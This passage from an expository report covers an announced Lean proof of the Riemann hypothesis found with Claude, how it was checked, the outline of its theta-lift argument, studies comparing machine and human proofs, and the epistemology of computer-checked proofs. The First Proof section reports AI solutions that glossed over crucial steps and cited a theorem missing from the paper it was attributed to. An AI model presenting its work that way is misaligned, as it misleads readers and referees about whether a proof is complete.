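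A small calculation shows the size of these errors. It uses a sum plotted in Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas of the proof, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. Adding up Λ(n)(y/n − 1) for all n up to y should give roughly

y log y − (1 + γ)y + log 2π,

where γ is about 0.577. For y = 10, only 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 contribute. The sum is 9.114 and the estimate is 9.092, so the error is about 0.02. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error stays within about 0.046√y, which is 0.15 here. A single zero with real part 0.6 would eventually push it far outside these limits.

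Before November, nobody could rule out such a zero. But in a preprint dated 30 September, cited in *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026), OpenAI proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Another preprint slightly improved this bound on 8 October.

### Code without a paper

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 Lean files with 17,374,215 lines. That is likely more Lean code than people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The note sketches where the ideas came from but doesn't contain the proof. Alpöge explained that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument, and that posting an enormous document nobody could read would be inappropriate.

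The announcement put the length of such a document at more than 250,000 pages. The following Monday, Alpöge wrote on X that this figure was a joke, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), which gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Alpöge also expected most of the material to turn out to be unnecessary.

The code proves more than the Riemann hypothesis. It also covers Dirichlet L-functions, variants of the zeta function that help number theorists study primes with a given remainder. One example is

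1/1^s − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …,

which distinguishes primes that leave 1 on division by 4 from those that leave 3. The generalized Riemann hypothesis for these functions says that every zero with a real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the archive, points out that two files contain the whole claim. One states four propositions, and the other proves them, together with Mathlib's own version of the Riemann hypothesis, by citing theorems from the remaining 175,185 files.

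### What the checks established

A reader who trusts the checks still has to know that the formal theorem says what it is supposed to say. For the zeta function, the Lean and Mathlib communities relied on the statement in Mathlib, which experts had vetted. Someone put that statement in a file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.

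The statements about Dirichlet L-functions were new, so people had to read them closely. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes the conditions one at a time to see what goes wrong. One condition is that the real part must be greater than 0. Consider the L-function that keeps only the odd terms of the zeta function:

1/1^s + 1/3^s + 1/5^s + … = (1 − 2^(−s)) ζ(s).

The factor 1 − 2^(−s) is zero at every integer multiple of about 9.06i, including s = 0. These zeros all have real part 0, so the statement would be false if it allowed real part 0.

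A Lean file can also introduce an axiom, an assumption that the kernel accepts without proof. An author could assume the Riemann hypothesis and "prove" it in one line. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also compared the Mathlib files used in the build with the official ones, byte for byte, which rules out an altered definition.

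Both mathematicians then compiled every file and ran it through Lean's kernel again. An independently written kernel, nanoda, accepted the complete proof in under half an hour. The result depends on 1,484,729 definitions and theorems, by Rubinstein's count. Rubinstein and Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a product of the company whose model had helped to find the proof. Readers don't have to take their word for the results, however, because Rubinstein published scripts for repeating the checks, Sutherland published logs, and dozens of other people rebuilt the archive.

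J. L. Nielsen argued in a manuscript that the proof was invalid because some of the properties it uses are vacuously true. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) examines this objection with an independent build and a dependency audit. If a lemma concludes that a lattice is "special", but the Lean definition of "special" holds for every lattice, the lemma establishes nothing. Such a definition cannot make the final theorem false, because later steps have to work from the actual definition, and the kernel would reject any step that needed more. But it does make the code harder to understand, since readers rely on names to guess what each piece is for.

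### From a bound on primes to the zeros

The end of the argument is the easiest part to explain. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) sets it out in seven pages. The proof shows that a certain sum over primes never exceeds its expected value by much. It gives no matching lower bound, but the upper bound is enough, because a zero off the critical line would add a wave to the sum that rises as far above the expected value as it falls below.

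For this to work, nothing else may cancel the wave. The sum gives primes different weights according to an auxiliary prime d. Let χ_d(n) be 1 if n leaves the same remainder as a square on division by d, −1 if it does not, and 0 if d divides n. Each term gets the weight 1 − χ_d(n). If d were 3, the primes 7 and 13 would have weight 0, while 2, 5 and 11 would have weight 2. The primes with weight 2 are called inert, because they stay prime in the number system that includes √−d. Leaving out a condition on remainders, Liu's error term is

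R(x) = Σ Λ(n)(1 − χ_d(n))(1/n − 1/x) − log x − c,

where the sum runs over all n up to x and c is a constant. The bound says that, for every δ > 0 and all large enough x,

R(x) ≤ C x^(−1/2 + δ),

where C is a constant that may depend on δ. Multiplying by x gives an error of about √x, as in the sum for y = 10.

The weights add a second set of waves, which come from the zeros of the L-function of χ_d. If one of these zeros coincided with the supposed zero of the zeta function, the two waves could cancel. The proof therefore uses a d whose L-function has no zeros in a region around the supposed zero. Holtz (2026) finds a suitable d in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* with the quadratic large sieve, an inequality about many such functions at once.

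Liu then applies the Mellin transform, which turns a function of x into a function of s. A zero of the zeta function to the right of the critical line would become a pole, a point where the transform is infinite, but the bound on R(x) rules out any pole there. The functional equation, a symmetry between s and 1 − s, also excludes zeros to the left, because each would have a mirror image on the right.

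People have produced variants of this step. In Naskręcki's atlas, the bound only has to hold on intervals from Y to Y^(3/2), such as from 10,000 to a million, as long as there are such intervals arbitrarily far out. Holtz uses an average over fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on). Naskręcki also formalized the deduction separately in Lean, with the bound on primes as an explicit assumption, and two kernels accepted it. The variants are good evidence that people understand the step, because finding them requires knowing how much of the bound the argument uses.

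### Multiplicity and Stepanov's method

The remaining task is to prove the bound on R(x). The approach derives from Sergei Stepanov's proof of a version of the Riemann hypothesis over function fields, where polynomials over a finite number system replace whole numbers. There the hypothesis concerns the number of solutions of an equation modulo p. For an elliptic curve, it means that the number a_p from the murmuration plots lies between −2√p and 2√p. The curve y² = x³ − x had a₅ = −2, which is within the limits of about ±4.5 for p = 5.

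Stepanov bounded the number of solutions from above by building a function that is zero at every solution, and zero many times over. A zero has multiplicity 3, for example, if the first two derivatives vanish there too. A polynomial has at most as many zeros as its degree, counting multiplicity. So if a polynomial of degree 12 vanishes three times at each solution, there are at most four solutions. With N solutions and multiplicity M, the rule is

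N ≤ degree/M.

In Stepanov's construction the degree is roughly Mp plus an error of size p. Dividing by M leaves p plus an error of size p/M, and if M is about √p, the error is about √p.

This method needs derivatives, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number such as 12 the way one differentiates a polynomial. According to Alpöge's note, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), this is the obstacle to carrying the method over. The proof gets around it by using a long chain of theta lifts instead of multiplicity.

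### A chain of theta lifts

The simplest theta function is 1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + …, whose exponents are the squares. Theta functions are closely related to modular forms, the highly symmetric functions in Zubrilina's work on murmurations. Automorphic forms generalize modular forms to larger groups of symmetries. A theta lift starts with an automorphic form for one group, multiplies it by a theta function in two sets of variables and integrates over one set. The result is an automorphic form in the other variables, for a different group. One can lift this form again, and so on.

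In Liu's version, the number of lifts, m, is the smallest power of 2 that is at least √x. For x = 100, m would be 16, and the first group would act on a space with 3²¹ (about 10.5 billion) dimensions. The argument applies only to much larger x, so the spaces in the proof are even bigger.

The proof compares two bounds on a determinant that measures the volume spanned by the lifted functions. An ordinary determinant shows why both bounds exist. The table

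```
1 2
3 4
```

has determinant −2. Because the entries are whole numbers and the determinant is not zero, its size must be at least 1. Its size also cannot exceed the product of the lengths of the rows, √5 × 5, or about 11.2. This second fact is Hadamard's inequality, which Liu uses for the upper bound.

The primes enter through derivatives of theta functions, because these derivatives are divisible by high powers of the inert primes. Similarly, differentiating x¹⁰ ten times gives 10! = 3,628,800, which is 2⁸ × 3⁴ × 5² × 7. If all the functions share such a factor, dividing it out gives smaller functions that still behave like whole numbers. The more the inert primes contribute, the larger this factor and the smaller the volume.

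Each lift repeats this effect. Ignoring some scaling, and writing E for the accumulated errors, Liu's two bounds have the form

A − E ≤ (log of the determinant)/(number of functions) ≤ A − mR + E.

The main term A appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves mR ≤ 2E, or

R ≤ 2E/m.

The errors grow more slowly than any fixed power of x, and m is at least √x, which gives the required bound. The bound is one-sided because the two estimates conflict only if R is too large. With a single lift, R could be as large as the errors, and the method would give nothing close to the Riemann hypothesis. The long chain divides the errors by √x, just as multiplicity divides them in Stepanov's proof.

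### Alpöge, Claude and OpenAI

According to Mowshowitz, the timeline in Alpöge's note starts with OpenAI's announcement of a Stepanov determinant on 6 October and ends with the generalized Riemann hypothesis on 16 November. Alpöge regarded OpenAI's argument as Stepanov's method without multiplicity, which in the terms above corresponds to a single lift.

Alpöge credits himself with the plan. He wanted to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and he looked for the corresponding situation over the whole numbers. According to the note, he and Claude together arrived at the move to chains of theta lifts. Claude then proposed a chain of length √X for a sum of length X. Alpöge gives this as one example of tens of such contributions, adding "And yet, what else could it be?" He also says Claude was far ahead of him towards the end.

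This is one participant's recollection, written within days of the event, and nobody else can easily check who thought of what. It is consistent with the structure of the proof. The analogy with Stepanov gives the plan, and a number theorist could have had that idea without being able to carry it out. Doing so required several technical subjects at once, and by his own account Alpöge had not mastered all of them. So when the proof passed the computer checks, even the person who had guided its discovery could not have explained all of it. By contrast, Alpöge and Furman had read and condensed the result on two thirds of the zeros before Anthropic announced it.

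### Two weeks of digestion

Naskręcki's atlas was online before midnight on the day of the release. It divides the argument into fourteen components and links each step to the Lean code. On 21 November Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide, written with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, that covers only the zeta function. A second version, posted the next day and still the latest on Rubinstein's page, has 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, but proves none of them outright. The guide also works through the simplest case in full, that of the lemniscate, a figure-eight curve connected with the elliptic curve y² = x³ − x.

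On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a new Lean proof of the same five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, less than 4% of the size of Mathlib, and a more readable edition has 300,000. Fukui counts 112,827 lines in the compact edition, including those that are not code, still about 150 times shorter than the original. By the next day, the compact edition had passed all the checks that Rubinstein and Sutherland had run on the original, and six kernels had accepted it.

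A reduction this large could come from deleting repetition or finding a shorter argument. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026), which traces definitions and theorems across three versions of the proof, notes that Sernau's edition calls itself a rewriting. Liu likewise follows what the manuscript calls Sernau's "shorter arrangement" of Alpöge's construction. Either way, the 17 million lines were a poor measure of how much mathematics the proof contains. The shorter code is weaker evidence of human understanding than Lamzouri's new proof about two thirds of the zeros, because Claude helped write the code and Sernau's team has not said how much of it any person could explain.

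Liu's written proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 27 November, and the current version covers the generalized hypothesis. It replaces references to the Lean code with proofs and citations of published mathematics. AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic helped with the drafting, reasoning and checking. Liu thanks Kaiwen Jin for pointing out an error, so at least one person has read part of it carefully. On 29 November Liu and the company Axiom Math separately released proofs for a wider family, the Dedekind zeta functions of certain number systems. Both proofs use determinants of theta lifts. Liu's begins by enlarging the number systems, whereas Axiom Math's first treats one class of them with a known formula and then deduces the result for the other.

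On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre of Cambridge's mathematics department to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Tao has proposed that authors should be able to give a clear, expert-level talk before they publish. Thorne, an outside expert, gave his talk eleven days after the release, which is fast for a proof that came without a paper. However, a talk can convey the strategy without covering the hundreds of pages behind it.

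Holtz's paper, described in its title as a Riemann hypothesis for humans, appeared the next day. It gives a short derivation of the theorem from a bound on inert primes and puts the remaining estimate into a form that does not depend on a choice of coordinates. But it doesn't derive the arithmetic bound that the whole proof relies on.

### The parts people can explain

The contents of Liu's manuscript show how unevenly the difficulty is distributed.

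| Part of Liu's proof | Pages |
|---|---|
| Setting up the prime sum and the automorphic forms | 48 |
| Finding enough independent functions | 126 |
| The upper bound on the determinant | 98 |
| Galois representations, needed for the lower bound | 99 |
| The lower bound on the determinant | 229 |
| From the bound on primes to the zeros | 7 |
| Appendices, mostly for the work on Galois representations | 62 |

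Rubinstein, Naskręcki, Liu and Holtz explain the seven-page part in somewhat different ways. People can also explain why the chain has length √x and why comparing two bounds on a determinant limits the primes. These explanations assume that the errors are small, and proving this takes up nearly all the other pages. A number theorist who knew only the outline could not tell that the errors stay small, or what would fail if the construction changed slightly.

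For that part of the argument, confidence still comes mainly from the Lean check. Liu's text is an alternative, but it is long and very new, and people would need time to absorb it even if it is entirely correct. The thirteen hypotheses in Rubinstein's guide mark off roughly the same part, so specialists can use them to see what still needs a readable proof.

Kevin Buzzard, whose four criteria the Lean and Mathlib communities applied to the proof, has said that nobody yet knows why the theorem is true. Fukui writes that mathematicians have not yet read and absorbed the argument. The proof's outline gives part of the reason the theorem is true, which is that too many inert primes would make a volume smaller than it can be. Buzzard's remark is fair if understanding the theorem includes knowing why the volume cannot be that small. Proving this lower bound is the longest part of Liu's proof.

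Others expect the proof to yield new ideas. Alpöge predicted in the note that people would simplify it massively, probably at once, and Sernau's edition partly confirmed this within five days. The extension to Dedekind zeta functions also suggests that the method is useful beyond a single problem. This report counts both the simplification and the extension as signs of understanding, but AI systems did an unknown share of the work, so it is hard to say how much people learned.

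It is also unclear how new the ideas are. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador recalls Tao saying in March that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Zador adds that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof didn't need a new type of mathematics. Using theta lifts in place of multiplicity does look like a new connection. Its ingredients are familiar, since Liu can cite published work on each of them, from Hermitian forms in the 1930s to recent research on Galois representations. So far, people have found nothing in the proof that depends on a concept they lack.

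Understanding the whole proof may still require knowing more subjects than any one person does. Specialists in theta lifts could come to understand the upper bound while others learn the Galois representations, and each group might have to trust the other's part for a time. A simpler proof of the lower bound would probably help most, because it would shorten the part that the current explanations leave out.

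## How do machine-written proofs differ from human ones, and can AI explain them?

Within five days of its release, the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis had shrunk from 17 million lines to about 76,000. Other AI-written proofs may also contain a lot of unnecessary material, which people can measure because formal proofs are data. The measurements show real differences from human proofs but are weak evidence of how well anyone understands the proofs. Experts who read AI-written mathematics give better evidence, and their main complaint is that the writing is weakest at the hardest steps.

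### Proof terms and intermediate claims

The tactics in a Lean proof generate a proof term, which is what the kernel checks. It is a tree in which each node is a step and the branches below it lead to the steps it depends on. Without the bookkeeping, the tree for a proof that a ≤ c + 1 whenever a ≤ b and b ≤ c looks like this:

```
a ≤ c + 1        because a ≤ c
   a ≤ c         because a ≤ b and b ≤ c
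      a ≤ b      given
      b ≤ c      given
```

The author could also prove a ≤ c first, name this claim and refer to the name in the last step. Logicians call such an intermediate claim, or lemma, a cut. Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that one can remove every cut by copying the claim's proof into each place that uses it, but the resulting proof may be enormous. The logician George Boolos gave an example whose proof takes a few pages with lemmas but would be too long to write down in the physical universe without them.

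*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) used cuts to compare human and machine proofs. The machine proofs came from a random sample of 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's library, with about 36,000 theorems. The human proofs came from Mathlib and two research efforts that people formalized in Lean, one on Fourier series and one on turning a sphere inside out.

Suppose a proof needs the same fact three times, for example that n(n + 1) is always even. Proving the fact takes 10 steps, and combining its three uses takes two more. If the proof repeats the 10 steps for each use, it has 3 × 10 + 2 = 32 steps. If it proves the fact only once, it needs those 10 steps, one to name the fact, three to refer to it and two to combine the uses, for a total of 16. This halves the proof, which Aryal counts as one bit of compression. If the proof needed the fact only once, naming it would add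 two steps and save none.

Aryal measures the available compression by removing all the cuts and looking for repeated pieces worth naming, whether or not the author had named them. A proof with two facts like the one above and four joining steps has 64 steps in full, 48 if the author names one fact, and 32 if the author names both. Naming only one achieves 0.42 bits of compression out of a possible 1, or 42%. Aryal adds up these bits over all proofs of at least ten steps in a collection.

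| | Mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs that their cuts make larger | 13% | 26% | 40% |
| Available compression realized | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| The same, in proofs without automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |

Automation here means tactics that solve a whole subproblem, for example in arithmetic, and write a long certificate into the proof term. These certificates are repetitive, and an author cannot name anything inside them. OpenAI's proofs call such tactics 21% of the time and Mathlib's only 4%, so the last row is the fairer comparison, and it still shows a gap, though a smaller one.

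OpenAI's proofs could be compressed by only 0.115 bits on average, which corresponds to shortening a proof by about 8%. Better cuts would halve the length of only 1.1% of the proofs.

### First impressions that failed

Some apparent differences between human and machine proofs did not hold up when Aryal checked them. The median OpenAI project has 27 steps per theorem, compared with 18.5 for the median Mathlib project, but most of this difference comes from automation, and the human research projects have 29. OpenAI's proofs leave more assumptions unused than Mathlib's, but so do the human research projects. In the first 67 OpenAI projects, the proofs appeared to save more than Mathlib's by reusing lemmas across theorems, but the difference was no longer statistically significant with 94 projects.

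One correction had the opposite effect and revealed a difference. A statistical model trained on Mathlib's proof terms at first rated the steps in OpenAI's proofs as no more surprising, on average, than Mathlib's own. But redundant claims, which are easy to predict, had lowered the average. Among proofs without such claims, OpenAI's were more surprising.

Claude Code wrote all the programs for the study under Aryal's direction, so it matters that Aryal could test them against known theorems. Under one theorem, only certain kinds of cut can create new cuts when removed. The first version of the program contradicted this theorem in more than half of the relevant Mathlib proofs. This meant the program was wrong, and Aryal found two errors in it.

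In another comparison, Aryal counts only the types of step in a proof, regardless of its subject. Every inference from a = b and b = c to a = c counts as the same type, whatever a, b and c are. By this measure, OpenAI's projects are 5.8 times as far from Mathlib as random sets of Mathlib projects are from the rest of the library. Treating each call to automation as a single step reduces this to 3.7. For the human research projects, the same change reduces the figure from 1.8 to 1.1, which is within the range expected by chance.

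However, this comparison does not control for subject matter. Apart from automation, the largest difference Aryal finds is in chains of inequalities, which OpenAI's projects may need more often because of their topics. Aryal did compare the source text of the proofs field by field, and OpenAI's text was less like Mathlib's in all 17 fields that the two libraries share. But about three quarters of the overall gap came from the names of lemmas and definitions, which can differ even when two proofs work the same way.

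### Does a tidier proof show more understanding?

A proof with fewer wasted steps is not necessarily easier to understand. In Mathlib itself, 74% of the cuts are claims that the proof uses only once. These claims save no steps, and Aryal's measure counts them as redundant, but they divide an argument into parts with a stated purpose, which readers usually want.

The measure also finds only exact repeats. If a proof shows separately that 5 × 6 and 8 × 9 are even, a mathematician may notice that n(n + 1) is always even and prove that instead. Aryal's program would find no repetition, because the two pieces differ. Yet noticing the general statement is much closer to understanding than naming a step that repeats exactly.

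Mathlib is an unusual standard, too, because contributors review and shorten its proofs before accepting them. The human research projects have been edited less, and they fall between Mathlib and OpenAI in every row of the table. Editing therefore probably explains some of the gap, but two research projects are too few to tell how much.

Averages also obscure the proofs that are hardest to read. *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra* (2026) reports the lengths of AI-generated Lean proofs about 445 finite semigroups, which are sets with an associative multiplication. The median proof has 334 lines, which a person can read. The longest has 333,557 lines and took more than a day to compile. Nine proofs make up nearly half of the generated text.

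Zador measured how widely five Lean proofs range across mathematics. With Claude's help, Zador grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields and assigned each proof's files to these fields. AI systems had found two of the proofs, for the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes. People had found the other three, for Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's theorem on Fourier series and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns sets with few different sums. The Riemann proof was the broadest, covering 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps join two different fields. The count of fields reflects how evenly the steps are spread, so a proof with nearly all its steps in one field would score only slightly above 1.

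Zador, who is not a mathematician, warns that software made the whole map from the text and code of the proofs. For Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes, it used only file names. Even with better sorting, the map could not show whether a difference between proofs comes from the prover or the theorem, because the five proofs are of five different theorems. For example, a human proof of the Riemann hypothesis might also have needed many fields.

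A broad proof may need readers from several fields, but it can still be clear. The unit distance proof applied number theory to plane geometry, and experts understood it within weeks. Zador suggests that people feel they understand something when they have a theory small enough to run in their heads. Such a theory is a much stronger kind of compression than naming repeated steps, and neither the map nor Aryal's programs measure it.

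### What referees thought of AI-written solutions

First Proof is a project that tests AI systems on problems mathematicians have solved but not yet published. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four systems ten such problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. Thirty experts graded the 39 solutions, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written them. Seventeen solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. The experts also commented on the writing, but a correct and comprehensible solution passed even if it was badly written.

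A recurring complaint was that the solutions worked through routine parts in meticulous detail and hurried over the most difficult steps. One solution to a problem about matroids, which generalize linear independence, was mostly clear, but it spent a long time on easy material and then covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited irrelevant works. Another solution, to a geometry problem, quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to a real paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem.

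In these cases the prose covered up a gap. Some other solutions were correct but, by the standards used so far, did little to help people understand the result. Two systems solved a problem about lattices, and according to one referee, one of these proofs followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". A referee found that the other proof was routine to check but not very useful for insight. All four systems solved a problem in topology, but none drew the figure that a mathematician would expect in that subject.

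Other solutions did better. The referees thought one answer in computability theory was perhaps slightly better written than a typical human solution. Another system solved a problem about a random process with a new argument that also proved a stronger intermediate result than the human solution did. All three referees rated this solution essentially flawless but still wanted better exposition, including a mention of the first lemma's important role before its proof.

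First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) tested five systems in October on ten problems with human solutions of at most twelve pages, and scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. ProofCouncil, which academics built by combining models from several companies, solved nine of the problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. First Proof (2026) still described the exposition as "generally weak". A third of ProofCouncil's answers had a negative average score for exposition, although *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that four received full marks.

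Both systems solved two more problems than in June. We cannot tell whether their writing also improved, since the June referees did not score exposition separately. The blind rounds covered only AI solutions, so we also cannot tell how ordinary human papers would have scored.

First Proof records what experts think of a text but doesn't measure what readers learn from it. To test this directly, researchers could give similar readers either a human or an AI proof of the same theorem, then ask them a week later to explain the key idea and try to adapt the argument to a slightly different problem. First Proof's problems would suit this experiment because each has a human proof and many also have correct AI proofs of comparable length.

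### Can a proof be too smooth?

Tao worries that AI polishing can remove the signs of difficulty, or "natural friction", that human authors leave in their proofs, making the proofs easy to read but hard to learn from. His example is a 1991 paper by the analyst Jean Bourgain, which Tao covered with frustrated notes when he was young. Struggling through papers like this one taught him how Bourgain thought, and he later sought them out.

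This is the experience of an exceptionally strong reader who persisted, and many others presumably gave up. The reports from First Proof support Tao's complaint that AI texts dwell on trivialities and neglect the hard parts. But the referees mostly asked for clearer structure, more motivation and better citations, which doesn't support the idea that rough writing helps. Readers need to know which steps are hard, but telling them directly would probably work as well as an awkward passage.

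Tao also wants authors to describe their insights and false starts, because these help other mathematicians digest a result. AI companies have published little of this. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that only ten of the proofs OpenAI released in October came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. For the rest, readers see the final argument but not what the model tried first.

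### AI as a guide to formal proofs

A more hopeful view is that AI can explain what a formal proof leaves unexplained. In the slide deck *Lean*, de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, argues that formal proofs need not be opaque. In one example, Claude Code proves that there are infinitely many primes and then explains the proof in ordinary language. The proof follows Euclid's strategy. For any n, take a prime p that divides n! + 1. If p were at most n, it would also divide n!, and therefore the difference between the two numbers, which is 1. No prime divides 1, so p is greater than n.

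The explanation is easy to follow, but people have explained this proof for more than two thousand years, so the model had plenty of examples to learn from. The other worked example, the formula for the sum of the first n whole numbers, is just as familiar. The slides also include no test of whether readers learned anything. A new machine proof is much harder to explain because there is no earlier explanation to draw on. Rubinstein's AI-assisted guide to the Riemann proof, for example, leaves its thirteen central hypotheses unproved.

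Formal proofs do have an advantage for readers, who can click on any definition and trace what each step depends on. De Moura's best evidence for this comes from the mathematician Peter Scholze, who in 2020 asked others to formalize a theorem of his because he still had some doubts about its proof. A team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze called Lean an assistant for navigating the "thick jungle" of the argument. But he had found the proof himself and knew what each part was for, while readers of a machine proof often start without that knowledge.

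### Checking an explanation against the proof

Lean checks the formal proof but not what people or machines write about it, so a fluent explanation can be wrong even when the theorem is certain. Something similar happened in the second batch of First Proof. A solution to the computability problem was correct in every technical detail, but a referee found its overview of the strategy "at best misleading".

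Larger proofs have the same problem. Aryal describes an October preprint by Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen, who argue that parts of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper don't match the Lean code. At one point the paper requires four additional derivatives and the Lean version uses five. Bastounis and colleagues do not conclude that the written proof is wrong. An explanation that differs from the code may describe another valid proof, and people could still learn from it why the theorem holds. But the Lean check doesn't cover that explanation, so experts have to verify it separately.

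Checking naturally starts with the statement of the theorem. According to Leech and colleagues, four days after OpenAI's October release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tries to automate a similar check for written proofs by having an AI system compare the original problem with only the block of the proof that states the theorem. The paper also turns the second batch of First Proof into a test for AI referees, using 16 solutions in which the human experts found 24 errors.

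The argument itself is harder to compare. *ProofDiff* (2026) presents a tool that compares two AI-written proofs argument by argument. One of its tests pairs a detailed proof of the mean value theorem (a basic result of calculus) with another model's revision, which had to be concise but complete. A shorter version may have lost an important step, and the same problem arises when comparing an explanation with a formal proof.

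It also helps to link each part of an explanation to a named result in the code. De Moura describes Verso Blueprint, a tool that puts text and Lean code in one document and shows how the results depend on one another. Lean checks the code, so a reader can be sure that the results the text refers to exist, but someone still has to judge whether the text describes them correctly.

Another check resembles the experiments in which researchers changed part of a small neural network and watched what happened. If an explanation includes the claim that a proof needs a certain condition at a certain step, a reader can delete that condition from the Lean file and compile it again. If the proof still passes, the explanation is wrong about the condition. If it fails somewhere else, the explanation is probably wrong about where the difficulty lies. The check is worthwhile because unused assumptions are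 fairly common, making up 12% of the assumptions in Aryal's median OpenAI project. It cannot show that an explanation identifies the main idea, but it would rule out some explanations that merely sound right.

Another option is to ask a person to explain the work. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submission for 2027 to come with a video of an author doing this. One reason, according to the programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. A video takes more effort to fake than a paper, but an author could still rehearse a script written by AI. The expert-level talk that Tao proposes is a stricter test, because someone in the audience can ask what goes wrong without one of the assumptions.

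## Does a verified proof that nobody follows give mathematical knowledge?

The day after the Riemann proof came out, the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib declared their "full confidence" that it was correct, in a statement that Landymore quotes. Nobody had read the proof from beginning to end. People who accept the theorem do so mainly because a computer checked it, and philosophers disagree about what kind of knowledge such a check gives. The debate goes back to Thomas Tymoczko's 1979 paper on the four-colour theorem.

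### Tymoczko's argument

Even the printed part of Appel and Haken's proof was hard to get through. Gamburd repeats their own account of what a reader must face: 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, 400 pages of microfiche and about 1,200 hours of computer time. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct the argument that Tymoczko built on this. In slightly simplified form, it runs:

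1. Proofs traditionally have three features. They convince people, a person can survey them, and mathematicians can formalize them.
2. The four-colour proof has the first and third features but not the second, because nobody could go through the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
3. People therefore have to trust the computer, and their reasons for trusting it are empirical.
4. So people know the four-colour theorem partly through something like an experiment.

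Philosophers call knowledge a priori if it rests on reasoning alone, and a posteriori if it depends on experience. Tymoczko concluded that the four-colour theorem was the first theorem known a posteriori, and that mathematicians would have to change their concept of proof to allow for it.

The idea that proofs must be surveyable comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, explains that a surveyable proof need not be short or easy, but people must be able to reproduce it and recognize it as the same proof. Tymoczko used the word more loosely, sometimes to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes to mean checking every step. Secco and Pereira clear this up with a distinction of Bassler's. A proof is locally surveyable if someone can check each step, and globally surveyable if someone can see why the steps together prove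 the theorem.

Specialists can survey the four-colour proof globally but not locally. They have begun to survey the Riemann proof globally, since they can explain how a bound on primes rules out zeros off the critical line. If Tymoczko's second premise refers to local surveyability, it is true of both proofs, and the dispute is about what follows from it.

### Trust in people and trust in computers

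Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a good mathematician writes a proof that a reader cannot follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and so is a computer's proof that uses ordinary methods. This is a good answer to the claim that the concept of proof has to change, but it doesn't explain how people know that the computer's proof is correct.

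Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that computer proofs have an empirical side but denied that this was new, because long calculations by hand have one too. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem only a posteriori, but added that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

The history of the four-colour proof supports Detlefsen and Luker. Its human part included a long argument that 487 rules for moving amounts between countries were correct. Over thirty years later, according to *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009), apparently nobody had independently checked that argument in full. Appel recalled an early talk on the proof at Berkeley where the audience split by age. People over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while people under forty could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculation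 were correct. The computer scientist Richard Lipton admitted in a blog post, *The Four Color Theorem* (2009), to believing the proof without first-hand knowledge. Lipton knew Appel's son well and liked the modest way Haken spoke about the work.

Refereeing can also fail outright. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the usual pyramid stack of oranges. Srivastava (2026) recounts in *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* that the proof relied so heavily on computation that the referees could not fully certify it. A large collaboration then wrote a complete formal proof. Mathematicians turned to a proof assistant here because they considered it more reliable than expert readers.

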